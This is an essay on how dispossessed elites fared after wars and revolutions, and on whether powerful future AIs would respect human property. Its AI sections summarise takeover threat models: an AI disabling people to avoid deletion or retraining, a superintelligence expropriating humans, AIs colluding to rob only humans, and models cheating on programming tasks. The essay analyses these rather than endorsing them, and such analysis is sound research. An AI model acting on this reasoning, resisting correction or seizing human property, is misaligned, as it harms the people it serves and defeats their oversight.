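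*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) uses census records to follow about 200,000 heads of household to 1870, 350,000 sons to 1900 and 130,000 grandsons to 1940. It compares households that were equally wealthy in 1860 but held different assets, for example mostly slaves in one and mostly land, livestock or a shop in another. If money keeps families at the top, the slaveholders' sons should have done worse than the sons of equally wealthy neighbours who held other assets.

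For most households, Ager and colleagues had to infer slave ownership from surnames, since some surnames in each county were associated with larger slaveholdings than others. At the 95th percentile of wealth, fathers with slaveholding surnames had about 15% less wealth in 1870 than fathers with other surnames who had been equally wealthy. About 80% of the first group had probably owned slaves, compared with 40% of the second. Since a difference of 40 percentage points in ownership went with a 15% gap in wealth, the implied loss for a slaveholder was about 38% relative to an equally wealthy non-slaveholder.

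By 1900 the slaveholders' sons had about closed the gap, and those from the richest tenth of families were 5–15% ahead. Roughly half of all wealth at that time was inherited, so if only money mattered, the slaveholders' sons as a whole should still have been 5–8% behind. The grandsons were somewhat more likely than their counterparts to have attended high school and to hold white-collar jobs. In the version published in 2021, Ager and colleagues are a little more cautious, writing that the sons "almost entirely recovered" and the grandsons "completely converged".

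The 1900 census didn't ask about wealth, so the study gives each son the typical wealth of people with his occupation in his area. A struggling merchant counts the same as a rich one in the same area. The method does pick up the fathers' losses in 1870, but it measures the sons' rank better than their wealth. The recovery was also only relative to other wealthy white Southerners. By 1870, Southerners at every wealth level had at least 50% less wealth than Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860. About a quarter of that regional loss was still visible among the sons, and a tenth among the grandsons.

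Some historians think the old elite fared much worse than this. C. Vann Woodward argued in 1951 that no American ruling class had ever lost its economic base so completely, and cited a study of 254 Southern industrialists in which about 80% came from families without slaves. But 79% of white households had owned no slaves, so slaveholders' sons were about as common among the industrialists as in the white population. That is a steep fall for families who had dominated Southern wealth, but the class did not disappear. Ager and colleagues cite other research that finds much more turnover among the very richest Southerners than among the richest Northerners during the 1860s.

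### How they recovered

Most planters in the American South kept their land after the Civil War. Proposals to break up the large estates had failed by 1866. Planters also got state legislatures to pass laws that made it harder for freed people to change employers. Freed people still had some bargaining power, because planters needed workers to pick the cotton. They refused to sign contracts or to work in gangs as they had under slavery, and many landlords had to let them farm separate plots for a share of the crop.

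But the comparison families had land too, often more of it, so land can't explain how the slaveholders' sons caught up with them. Ager and colleagues doubt that the explanation is inherited talent or business skill. In towns, the comparison families often had their money in trade or manufacturing and presumably knew as much about business as the slaveholders did. Slaveholders there lost up to 35% relative to those families, but their sons still caught up. Forcing enslaved people to work in gangs also did little to prepare slaveholders for negotiating with tenants.

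Ager and colleagues put more weight on marriage and connections. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families, and into ones that had lost less than their own. This evidence is rather indirect, because the researchers had to infer a wife's background from her first name, her age and the state where she was born. Local histories support the same explanation, though. Edward Copelan came from a Georgia plantation family that had lost its slaves and much of its wealth. He left farming, took a job as a clerk and became a very successful merchant. In North Carolina, more than 60% of the mill owners in the growing textile industry came from prominent planter or farming families.

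These tests can only detect an advantage that slaveholders had over equally rich neighbours. Men in both groups had usually been to school and could keep accounts, unlike many poorer Southerners. If that kind of education got sons in both groups into good jobs, the comparison wouldn't show it. So the study is strong evidence that sons could recover their rank without their fathers' money, but weaker evidence about what they used instead.

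### Landlords' grandchildren in China

China's communists tried much harder to keep the old elite down. Around 1950 they sorted rural families into classes, gave the landlords' land to poorer peasants and killed hundreds of thousands of landlords, possibly many more. Children inherited their family's class label. During the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, a landlord's son had very little chance of a university place or a good job.

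*Persistence Through Revolutions* (2020), by Alberto Alesina and four co-authors, uses local archives, censuses and household surveys to study the long-run results. The revolutions made people much more equal for a generation, but people whose grandparents belonged to the old elite now earn about 16% more than others and have about 11% more years of schooling. They are also less averse to inequality and more likely to believe that hard work brings success. Alesina and his co-authors conclude that families passed on knowledge, skills and values, and that ties among relatives also survived.

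A lead of 16% is a far smaller advantage than that of a landlord whose tenants paid him a large part of their harvest. Families did not get their estates back, since rural land in China still belongs to village collectives. The timing suggests that they regained their rank because the government restored competitive university entrance exams in 1977 and began to tolerate private business soon afterwards. A habit of study does little for a family until universities will admit its children and employers are allowed to hire them.

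Something similar seems to have happened three centuries earlier, when the Ming dynasty fell. Shiue and Keller (2025), in *People versus Places*, find that elite families adapted and persisted, while the regions that suffered the most destruction did badly for a long time. Families that had seen more of the destruction moved towards careers in the civil service, which men entered by passing exams, and passed this ambition on more strongly to their descendants. This was a sensible response to losing land and buildings, because an education can't be seized or destroyed in the same way. It also depended on the new rulers continuing the exams. The Manchus, who founded the next dynasty, needed literate Chinese officials to run a country far larger than their own, so they were holding the exams again within two years of taking Beijing.

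### Russia's educated estates

Imperial Russia divided its people by law into estates, such as nobles, clergy, merchants, peasants and the *meshchane* (townspeople below the rank of merchant). The Bolsheviks abolished these categories within weeks of taking power in 1917, and went on to seize the land, the factories and most of the larger houses. Scholars often assumed that the old social order had disappeared too, and some leading Western sociologists treated Communist Party membership as the main division in Soviet society.

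Lankina argues in *The Estate Origins of Democracy in Russia* that much of the old order survived in the professions. Her evidence includes archives, family papers, interviews and statistics from before, during and after communism. In the Volga city of Samara, for example, people from the old educated estates carried their values into the university, the public library, the archives and the museum. She concludes that some of the Soviet middle class came from these families and that the state had trained the rest in its rush to industrialise.

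Lankina also finds that regions where more people had belonged to the educated estates gave more votes to parties that favoured democratic reform in 1917, and had more competitive elections and a freer press in the 1990s. These regional patterns can't show by themselves that families passed down political values, because a trading city might stay open to new ideas for other reasons, such as its schools or its position on a river. Her explanation is plausible because of the family histories. *Integrating Continuity and Change in the Study of Soviet Society*, a critical review, objects that she pays little attention to what the Bolshevik leaders thought, and that supporters and opponents alike believed 1917 had changed the world.

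Both can be right, because they concern different kinds of survival. A doctor's daughter who became a doctor in 1935 had kept her family's rank, or much of it. But the family had lost its property, and people like her father no longer had parties or newspapers to represent them. The Bolsheviks allowed the rank to survive partly because they needed the skills of the people who held it. In 1918 Lenin defended paying high salaries to "bourgeois specialists", though he disliked it, and the Red Army took on tens of thousands of former tsarist officers during the civil war.

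Old ruling classes have had much less success in regaining power from revolutionaries. Levitsky and Way (2022) find that autocracies born of violent social revolution are extraordinarily durable. Soviet communism lasted 74 years, and the revolutionary regimes in China, Cuba and Vietnam are still in power after more than sixty. In the American South, the old elite faced no revolutionary party, only an occupying army that the North grew unwilling to keep there. By the time that army withdrew its protection from the Southern state governments in 1877, white Democrats, many of them from the old elite, had taken back most of those states.

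### Who got the land in France

Owners can lose the asset itself, as they did in the French Revolution. In November 1789 the National Assembly, desperate for money, put all Church property at the nation's disposal. Local governments began to auction it about a year later and eventually sold more than 700,000 properties, about 6.5% of the country. From 1793 the state also sold another 3.5% that had belonged to *émigrés*, people who had fled the Revolution.

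Finley, Franck and Johnson (2020), in *The Effects of Land Redistribution*, studied 194 districts that had held different amounts of Church land. Where local governments sold more of it, farms were larger in 1862 and land ownership was more unequal. Within the same region, a district where the share of land confiscated was ten percentage points higher also had wheat yields about 9% higher in 1841. Finley and colleagues attribute the higher yields to clearer property rights. Before 1789, several parties could hold feudal claims on the same field, and anyone who wanted to drain it had to negotiate with all of them. An auction gave one buyer a clear title. The advantage faded during the century as other districts slowly sorted out their titles too.

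The study tracks land rather than families, and there is no national record of how much each buyer got. Still, it shows that confiscation need not make ownership more equal. Auctions favour people who already have money, and wealthy bidders dominated the sales in the Corbières, a wine region in the south. The flight of the *émigrés* seems to have had the opposite effect, since other research that Finley and colleagues cite found that land ownership became more equal where more people had fled. A government that seized AI companies and auctioned the shares to pay its debts would probably repeat the outcome of the Church sales, replacing one set of rich owners with another.

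Some *émigré* families kept their land because the law gave relatives ways to stop a sale. The others had to wait for a sympathetic government. When the monarchy returned in 1814, the king promised buyers of confiscated land that they could keep it, since there were too many of them to antagonise. In 1825 his successor's government gave the former owners state bonds with a face value of nearly a billion francs. Another revolution drove that king out in 1830, but by then the families had their bonds, and the buyers kept the land.

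### What a dispossessed family could still sell

In China, Russia and the American South, families that had lost much of their wealth recovered mainly by getting into good occupations. Even people who hated them would pay for their work. This suggests that full automation would make it harder for a family to recover after losing its property, though none of these studies is about an economy without paid work.

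Suppose two families have lost everything. The children of the formerly rich family can earn $120,000 a year because they are well educated, and the other family's children can earn $60,000. Each household spends $50,000 a year. After twenty years, ignoring interest, the first has saved $1.4 million and the second $200,000. The old wealth gap has returned, although nobody inherited any money. If machines do both jobs more cheaply, neither household earns anything, and the better education no longer helps the first one save.

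Ager and colleagues credit marriage and connections more than skill, which complicates this. Some connections provided jobs, such as a clerk's position in a cousin's shop, and those jobs would disappear. But connections also provided capital, and a family that had lost its shares could still marry into one that had kept them. This would help only families whose friends had kept something. Connections helped in the South because slaveholders lost unequal amounts. They would have been much less use to a Chinese landlord in 1952, because all his friends were landlords who had lost their land too.

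Values such as patience might also keep some of their worth. If the state paid everyone a stipend that was more than they needed, patient families could save part of it and could earn very high returns. They would pull ahead of neighbours who spent everything, but they would hardly ever catch up with people who had kept their machines, because those people would earn the same returns on vastly more capital. Families that expect to lose their property, like everyone else, would therefore do best to use their skills while somebody still wants them.

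### How often great fortunes were levelled

In *The Great Leveler*, the historian Walter Scheidel surveys inequality from the Stone Age to the present and concludes that only violent shocks have reduced it by much. The four kinds he names are wars that mobilise whole populations, revolutions that transform society, the collapse of states, and deadly plagues. Even these didn't always reduce inequality, and when they did, it usually rose again. He thinks land reform, debt relief, economic crises, democracy and education have either done too little or depended on violence.

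Plagues and mass warfare reduced inequality partly because people's labour and military service were valuable, so these shocks would probably reduce it much less under full automation. War could still destroy factories and wipe out savings through inflation, as the world wars did, but survivors without property would gain little from it. If Scheidel is right about the past, revolution and state collapse would be the shocks most likely to level fortunes in an automated economy.

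Hoyer (2018), in *Pulling a Little Optimism Out of a Very Grim Account*, admires Scheidel's book but complains that it collects cases that fit his theory without systematically testing it against those that don't. To establish the theory, Scheidel would have to show that inequality fell where there was a shock and stayed high where there was none. Portugal largely escaped the violence of the Second World War, yet inequality there dropped sharply, and Scheidel says only that the reasons "remain to be explained". Several Latin American countries also became more equal for a time in the 1950s and 1960s without any recent shock. Hoyer adds that Scheidel considers peaceful reforms one at a time, as single events, when a combination of them sustained for decades might reduce inequality more. This objection seems fair, though it weakens the claim that violence is necessary more than the claim that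 the largest reductions followed violence.

The book's evidence on inequality doesn't show how often rich families fell, because inequality can drop while the same families stay on top. In the South, the white household at the 90th percentile was 14 times as rich as the median one in 1860 and 10 times as rich in 1870, but many of the same families were doing well again by 1900. Rich families can also lose their estates without wealth becoming less concentrated, as when a new ruler confiscates the estates and gives them to his own supporters.

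### Why a list of cases gives no probability

Counting these cases cannot establish whether owners usually lose or families usually recover, because the cases are not a random sample. Historians write much more about elites that fell than about elites to whom little happened.

Suppose there have been 100 elites, and 20 of them lost everything. If historians have written about 90% of the falls and 10% of the survivals, a reader will find 18 falls and 8 survivals. Falls then make up almost 70% of the recorded cases, although only 20% of the elites fell. Nobody knows the real percentages, so we can't use arithmetic to correct the distortion.

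A list of cases also distorts the risk by ignoring how long each elite lasted. The Roman senators stayed rich as a class for more than five centuries after Augustus became emperor, while the samurai lost their stipends within a decade of the shogun's fall, yet each group counts as one collapse. The senators' rate was one collapse in more than fifty decades. For someone who wants to know whether shares will still be worth anything in 2040, the rate per decade matters more than whether every elite eventually falls.

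Studies of recovery tend to err in the other direction, because they can only follow families who are still there. More than a million people left Russia after 1917, and a survey of grandchildren would miss a Chinese landlord who died childless in 1951. If the worst-hit families are missing, the rest will look more resilient than the whole group was. Ager and colleagues have a milder version of this problem. They could match only about a fifth of the men in the 1860 census to a later one, and the matched men had been richer than average, so the study gives extra weight to matched men who resemble those it could not match.

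To estimate reliably how much families keep after revolution or defeat, researchers would have to list rich families in many countries before anyone knew which countries would have a revolution, then follow them all, including those who emigrated. Ager and colleagues come closest, because they start with everyone in the 1860 census rather than with families who later became known for ruin or success. But they study only one war in one country, and the losers kept their land.

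## Whether AI systems would respect human ownership

In the past, kings, generals and revolutionaries decided what happened to property. AI systems might decide instead if they come to pursue their own goals and grow strong enough to resist their owners. Several researchers think such systems would still have reasons to let people keep their property, but most of these reasons depend on people still having something to offer.

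### Trade as an alternative to war

Under current law an AI system is its developer's property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that this makes conflict likely once an AI is capable and its goals differ from the developer's. The developer gains by deleting or retraining the AI, and the police and courts would help the developer do so. The AI can foresee this, so it gains by disabling people first. Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players and measure what each gets in arbitrary units.

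| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs nothing |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans nothing, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AI systems are both better off at peace than at war, but each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because no court would survive to enforce it against the winner.

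Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and an ordinary court could enforce a deal that small. In their model, each trade gives each side 3 units, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 units it could win by attacking.

This calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more trades are needed, but if the two sides are impatient enough, no number of trades is enough. If each side values each trade 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. It beats an attack only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. Partners who trade every day could meet that condition while valuing next year's income almost 20% less than this year's, but partners who trade once a year would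 have to value next year's income almost as much as this year's. Trade also doesn't remove the danger of a panic, because an AI that expects people to attack still does best by attacking too. People would therefore have to convince it that they meant to keep trading.

People must have something AIs want to trade for. AIs might buy people's land or minerals, but people can sell those only once, so lasting trade depends on human labour. Salib and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage will keep that labour valuable. An AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers and save the chips for harder problems. But people also use energy, and an AI that was short of energy would do better to maintain the servers itself and seize the power stations. They concede that their proposal fails if human labour loses its value, as it would under full automation, or if an AI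 can win a war while losing almost nothing.

### When a superintelligence would take only part

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an AI that is far stronger than people and cares nothing for them. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson finds four reasons why it might not take everything:

- People may still be able to punish it, for example by limiting its electricity, and they will do so if this costs them less than the theft.
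- People may be able to move to the territory of a rival AI that steals less.
- If they can't leave, a patient AI may behave like Olson's stationary bandit and take only part of each year's output, so that people keep producing.
- If the AI has only one chance to steal, people can refuse to produce more than they need to live on until it pays in advance. Thompson adapts this from research on bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

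How far an AI's patience protects owners depends on what it could still take after stealing everything once. Let *S* be what it gets in the first year by taking everything, *T* what it gets each year from a moderate tax, and *s* what it can take in each year after the theft. If δ is the value it puts on a dollar next year compared with a dollar now, it prefers the tax when δ is at least (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*). The table assumes that *S* is 100 and *T* is 40.

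| Yearly take after a total theft | The AI prefers the tax if it values next year's dollar at |
|---|---|
| 10 | 67 cents or more |
| 25 | 80 cents or more |
| 35 | 92 cents or more |
| 40 or more | no value below a full dollar is enough |

The case Thompson has in mind is close to the top row of the table, because people who have lost everything produce little. Automation moves the AI's situation down the table, since seized machines keep working. Once seized machines yield as much as the tax would have brought in, their owners are unprotected, however patient the AI is. Thompson argues that an AI would probably be very patient, because it has no natural lifespan. But a patient AI would also have more reason to spend years building machines to replace the miners.

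Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people cannot punish the AI, cannot leave, and face an AI that cares little about the future. But the ability to leave and the AI's concern for the future protect people only if they produce something the AI wants. Otherwise, it loses nothing when they move to a rival or lose their incentive to work. Full automation would therefore remove both safeguards together, and a refusal to produce would no longer harm the AI. People could still punish the AI without producing anything, but only while they controlled the electricity or something else it needed.

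Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay the AI to stop. But it's hard to see what they would pay with if the AI had no use for their work and could take anything else they owned.

### Fear of being next

Owners who have nothing to sell may still keep their property if other owners defend it. The political scientist Barry Weingast modelled this in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). In his model, a ruler can rob either of two groups of subjects, and he succeeds unless both groups resist, in which case he loses power.

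Suppose the ruler can take $4 million a year from a group, and resisting costs each group $1 million. If he robs the first group, the second saves $1 million by not helping it resist. But the first group then has no reason to help when he turns on the second, which stands to lose $4 million every year from then on. The second group therefore does better by helping the first resist, unless it values next year's income at less than a fifth of this year's. If the ruler expects both groups to resist, he doesn't try to rob either of them.

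In another stable outcome, the ruler robs one group indefinitely and keeps the other loyal by leaving it alone or sharing the proceeds. To avoid this, the groups have to agree on which acts they will resist together. Weingast thought constitutions could help by making the limits on the ruler clear.

This kind of protection depends on each group's help being worth having. If one group is too weak for its resistance to matter, the other gains nothing by defending it. People living among much stronger AIs could easily be that weak.

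Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs that owned property would have a reason to respect human property, because taking it would make their own less secure. He would let AIs with lasting goals earn wages and own assets, so that they came to rely on the same legal system as people. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, he doesn't assume that anyone would still want human labour. People could live on income from land and shares instead.

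Assadi's main example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could change the Constitution to take it, and would easily win a civil war if Alaskans resisted. He thinks they refrain mainly because owners everywhere would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing.

A rough calculation shows how much AIs would have to fear being expropriated next for that fear to protect human property. Suppose AIs own 95% of all wealth, and they seize the rest from people and divide it in proportion to what each AI already has. Each AI becomes about 5% richer. Ignoring the cost of the seizure, an AI loses on balance if its own chance of losing everything rises by more than 5 percentage points. If people own less, less fear is needed to protect them, but if the AIs are sure that nobody will turn on them next, even a tiny gain is worth taking.

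Assadi also cites Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned grain between 1918 and 1921. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. The civil war caused some of that damage. More importantly, the Bolsheviks were taking grain from the peasants who grew it, and Alaskans work too, so neither example shows what happens when the victims produce nothing.

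The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objects that AIs could agree to rob only those who do no useful work, which would leave productive AIs with little to fear. Assadi answers that better AIs will eventually make today's AIs obsolete, and the obsolete ones will then be living on their savings, as people will be. Today's AIs therefore wouldn't want a rule that lets others rob anyone who has stopped being useful. Developers might keep old AIs useful by upgrading them, but Assadi asks why they couldn't upgrade people too. Filan thinks that would probably be harder, since nobody designed the human brain to be upgraded.

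The strongest AIs might be sure that they will never become obsolete, but Assadi thinks they could still respect human ownership, because violating it would frighten weaker AIs into striking or demanding higher wages. Filan suggests that the strong AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first, and that small systems may always be better suited to simple, repetitive jobs, so the strong AIs would just have to build more of them.

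All of this assumes that AIs can't fully trust one another. If they could make a binding agreement to rob only humans, none of them would have to fear being next. Assadi expects them to be better at such agreements than people, but not perfect. Current AI systems run on neural networks, which are hard to inspect, so if several parties built an AI together to enforce a deal, one of them might plant a hidden weakness in it.

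Assadi's argument also depends on AI gaining power gradually, because a single AI that quickly outgrew everyone else would have no partners to frighten. He puts the chance of runaway software improvement at 5–10%, partly because developers couldn't produce many more chips so quickly. In the interview he guesses that the risk of human extinction or enslavement would be around 5–10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

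### Whether the line could fall between humans and AIs

AIs might instead keep a secure property system among themselves and exclude people from it. Assadi doubts this because large differences in sophistication don't usually lead to theft. Amazon is far more elaborately organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, and it doesn't seize his stall. But Amazon has no army, and both are subject to the same courts and police, so the comparison doesn't show what Amazon would do if it controlled the police.

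Slavery shows that a legal system can protect some people's property very well while denying property to others. In 1705 Virginia's legislature ordered parish officers to seize the horses, cattle and hogs of enslaved people and sell them for the benefit of the poor. White Virginians don't seem to have worried that their own herds would be seized too. Southern courts went on enforcing their deeds and debts for another century and a half, while the law treated a growing number of people as property. Some enslaved people still kept animals because their owners tolerated it, but they controlled the animals without legally owning them, and a slaveholder could end that arrangement at any time.

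English law excluded wives in a different way. Under the doctrine of coverture, a husband owned his wife's movable property and wages, controlled her land and collected the rent. She could own property again if he died first. Rich fathers often avoided these rules by putting property in trust for their daughters. The courts applied the rules for centuries without making men's property less secure, and Parliament dismantled most of them only in 1870 and 1882.

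In both cases, the people the system protected knew they would not lose that protection. No husband could become a wife, and Virginia law made a child's slavery follow the mother's, so white families had no reason to fear enslavement. Old age is different, because most workers expect to reach it. Assadi's argument works if AIs think of human uselessness as something like old age. A rule that anyone may rob useless owners would lead them to think this way, because they could become useless too. But they could instead adopt a rule that anyone may rob human owners, which would never apply to an AI.

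Assadi considers it important that people would at least begin in the same legal system as the AIs. In his view, the closest historical case to a rational total expropriation is Tasmania, where British settlers and Aboriginal Tasmanians had no law in common. A colonial agent, George Augustus Robinson, did negotiate with the surviving groups in the early 1830s, although Assadi writes that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. About 200 people moved to Flinders Island after Robinson promised them protection, and in 1846 some of them petitioned Queen Victoria, describing their move as an agreement with the governor. They could bargain, but British law had never recognised them as owners of the land.

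Belonging to the system at the start does not guarantee that a group will keep its property, however. Assadi bases his reasoning on the lines by Martin Niemöller, the pastor who didn't speak out against the Nazi regime until it came for people like him. German Jews had full property rights in 1932, and about ten years later the state had taken nearly everything they owned. Most other German owners kept their homes and factories, and private firms went on working for the regime. Assadi attributes such persecution to irrational ideology, which AIs might not share. But the German case shows that a government can rob one group within a legal system without frightening the rest into giving up work.

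The insiders are more likely to suffer when the victims owe them money. Salib and Goldstein cite an account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. The merchants' creditors couldn't recover what they were owed, and foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones. England's expulsion of its Jews in 1290 caused much less trouble for Christian owners. Jewish lenders had been a useful source of taxes for the Crown, but heavy taxation had left them with little more to take. Edward I expelled the Jews and claimed the debts they were owed, and Parliament granted him a large tax.

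People might be somewhat safer if AIs lent them money, because AIs that robbed their debtors would have trouble getting repaid. Owning shares in the same companies as AIs would protect people less, since deleting all the human names from a share register would leave each AI shareholder with a larger part of the company.

### AI that carries existing law forward

AIs might respect human property without gaining anything by it, if developers trained them to. Companies such as OpenAI publish specifications that describe how their models should behave. An AI aligned in this sense follows the requests that its specification allows users, the developer and the government to make. If the specification required it to obey national law, and it reliably did so, it would keep honouring deeds and share registers long after people had stopped being useful. The officials and large shareholders who oversaw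 the change would mostly want to keep their own wealth and might have little time to design anything new, so existing property law could survive largely because nobody replaced it.

This avoids the problem of where AIs would draw the line, but it depends on training working very well. Developers train models mostly on ordinary requests, and good behaviour there may not carry over to a superintelligence that could seize power. Some models have cheated on programming tasks, so training hasn't fully instilled even today's rules in them. Someone inside a company could also rewrite the specification to serve themselves, though a secret change would need the help of several skilled colleagues, any of whom might report it.

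Even if AI systems always obeyed the law, owners could still lose their property. A legislature could tax capital at 100%, and a law-abiding AI would collect the money. An AI could also acquire property legally, for example by persuading people to sign contracts they didn't understand. The United States similarly obtained much Native American land through sales that were valid on paper.

### Governments without people in them

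Borretti argues in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that after the state has taken the owners' property, competition between states would soon push lawmakers out of power too. Human leaders have to sleep, and they know far less than the AIs that advise them. If their country were attacked, its AI could organise a counter-attack before they woke up. States that handed more decisions to AI would therefore have an advantage in any conflict. Presidents and generals would keep their titles, but AIs would write the reports they read and the list of options they chose from.

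One objection is that open societies have outcompeted autocracies, so a state in which people and AIs worked together might beat one run entirely by machines. Borretti replies that people ran both sides in those contests, and that forms of government would hardly matter if one side were far more intelligent than the other. That is plausible for a war against a superintelligence, but here both states could have one. The outcome would then depend on how much a state loses by letting people overrule its superintelligence.

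Missile defence requires much faster decisions than pension law, where a state could let its legislature deliberate for months without exposing itself to invasion. People could therefore keep deciding who owns what for some time after they stopped directing battles. But their decisions would take effect only if the automated forces obeyed them, and the pressure to remove people from control would be greatest in those forces.

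Competition could also put a state at a disadvantage if it supports people who produce nothing. Suppose an economy grows in proportion to what it reinvests, and a state that reinvests everything grows by 30% a year. A rival that first spends 2% of its output on its people grows by 29.4%, and after twenty years the first economy is only about 10% larger. A gap of that size would seldom decide a war. If the rival spends 20% of its output on its people, it grows by 24%, and after twenty years the first economy is more than two and a half times as large as the rival's. Such competition would be much more dangerous to owners who consumed a large part of national income than to a population living on a small part of it.

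## How long legal promises to weak groups have lasted

While people still have bargaining power, they could press the state to guarantee them support by law, but it is hard to know whether the law would last once they lost that power. Governments have made formal promises to lenders, deposed princes and ordinary residents, and what happened to those promises gives some idea of what a law or constitution can do by itself.

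### England's lenders and landowners after 1688

Lending to a king of England used to be risky. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million he owed London bankers, who had no practical way to make him pay. In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Dutch prince William of Orange invaded with the support of leading English politicians. James II fled, and William took the throne on terms that left the Crown dependent on Parliament for money.

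Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that this settlement made the Crown's promises credible. Parliament consisted largely of landowners and merchants, some of whom lent to the government. It voted the taxes and set particular ones aside to pay the interest on particular loans. A king who defaulted would have lost the next year's taxes and the next loan, and Parliament had already helped to remove two kings. Lenders seem to have believed these promises. The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1731.

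The economic historian Gregory Clark (1996) tested a broader claim, that the revolution had made private property safer in general. If buyers of land fear losing it, they pay less for each pound of rent. Suppose a field brings in £10 a year. Buyers who consider it safe and want a 5% return will pay £200. If they see a 2% chance each year of losing the field, they will want about 7% and pay £143. Removing that fear would raise the price by 40%. Clark examined returns on English property between 1540 and 1800 and found no break in 1688. *1689: Uncovering the World New Institutionalism Created*, an essay on LessWrong, reports that two decades of further research strengthened his case against linking the revolution to the Industrial Revolution. In a later book, quoted in *economic history quote of day* (2008), Clark argues that the institutions growth requires existed long before growth began.

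Clark's evidence and North and Weingast's are compatible because landowners and the king's creditors hold different claims, and land prices reveal little about whether the king will repay a loan. North and Weingast's figures do concern loans, but interest rates took almost forty years to fall, and peace and better financial markets probably explain some of the decline. The political scientist David Stasavage argues that lenders trusted the government more when the Whigs, the party many of them supported, were in power. If he is right, the lenders' security came partly from having political allies in Parliament.

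Neither group was weak, since landowners sat in Parliament and ran local government as magistrates, and the state needed new loans for nearly every war of the following century. The settlement shows that law can bind a ruler when the people it protects can punish him for breaking it.

### The princes of India

The princes of India are a better test, because they gave up their power in exchange for the promise. At independence in 1947 they ruled hundreds of states with 28% of the new country's population, according to a court judgment extract reproduced by Tax Management India. Nearly all agreed to join India and soon handed over their governments, though Hyderabad, the most populous state, held out until Indian troops invaded in 1948. In return, princes got yearly tax-free payments called privy purses. A judgment of the Supreme Court of India (2019) describes an agreement that promised one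 nawab 700,000 rupees a year. The constitution of 1950 guaranteed the purses and charged them directly to the government's revenues, so Parliament didn't have to approve them each year.

By 1968 members of the upper house were debating bills to end the purses (Rajya Sabha, 1968). In September 1970 an amendment to end them passed the lower house but fell one vote short of the two thirds it needed in the upper house. The constitution promised purses only to rulers whom the president recognised, so the next day the president withdrew recognition from all of them, and the payments stopped at once. The order for Gwalior, which Casemine reproduces, is one sentence long.

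In December the court ruled in *Madhav Rao Jiwaji Rao Scindia v. Union of India* (1970) that the orders were illegal, so the guarantee held at first. But Prime Minister Indira Gandhi then called an early election, won more than two thirds of the seats in the lower house, and got her amendment passed by the end of 1971. Former rulers later argued that Parliament couldn't break promises so basic to the constitution, even by amendment. The court rejected this argument in *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao v. Union of India* (1993).

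The princes' purses lasted almost 22 years under the constitution, much longer than the samurai's stipends survived the fall of the shogun. Hereditary payments to a few hundred rich men were easy to attack in a poor democracy. Money doesn't explain their end very well, since they cost around 50 million rupees a year, a tiny part of the government's budget, and inflation had already roughly halved the value of the fixed amounts. Under the constitution, the princes' opponents needed a two-thirds majority instead of a simple one, which took them about fifteen more months to get.

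The princes' private property lasted longer than their purses. They had kept palaces, land and jewels when they gave up their states, and in 2019 the Supreme Court was still deciding how the nawab's heirs should divide his estate. Taxes and land reform took a good deal from many families, but ending the purses didn't affect the property they held in their own names.

### Alaska's dividend

Few Indian voters had any stake in the purses, whereas almost every Alaskan gets the state's oil dividend. In 1976 Alaska's voters amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a public wealth fund, the Permanent Fund, and to bar politicians from spending the principal. The 73-word clause doesn't mention a dividend (Hall 2026, *Alaska's Biggest Fiscal Hurdle*, a presentation by a state legislator).

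The dividend comes from an ordinary law. The state takes 21% of the fund's net income over five years and divides half of that among eligible residents. If the fund earned $20 billion over five years and 600,000 people qualified, each would get $3,500. The payment is very popular. In an advisory vote in 1999, 83% of voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on state government.

Low oil prices later caused a large budget deficit. In 2016 the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed roughly half of it. One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed a permanent transfer to residents that no governor could veto. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution bans reserving state revenue for a special purpose, because its framers wanted elected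 officials to keep control of spending. The court held that the 1976 exception to this ban covers money put into the fund but not income paid out of it. The dividend therefore needs a new appropriation every year, and the governor can cut it.

These are the amounts per person in the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* and the state's later announcements.

| Year | Dividend | Year | Dividend |
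|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | 2021 | $1,114 |
| 2016 | $1,022 | 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2017 | $1,100 | 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2018 | $1,600 | 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2019 | $1,606 | 2025 | $1,000 |
| 2020 | $992 | 2026 | $1,200 |

The 2025 payment was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The 2026 figure includes $200 of energy relief. Keithley's *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (2026) estimates that the formula still in law would have paid about $3,900. Keithley campaigns for the dividend, but the governor proposed a similar amount for 2025.

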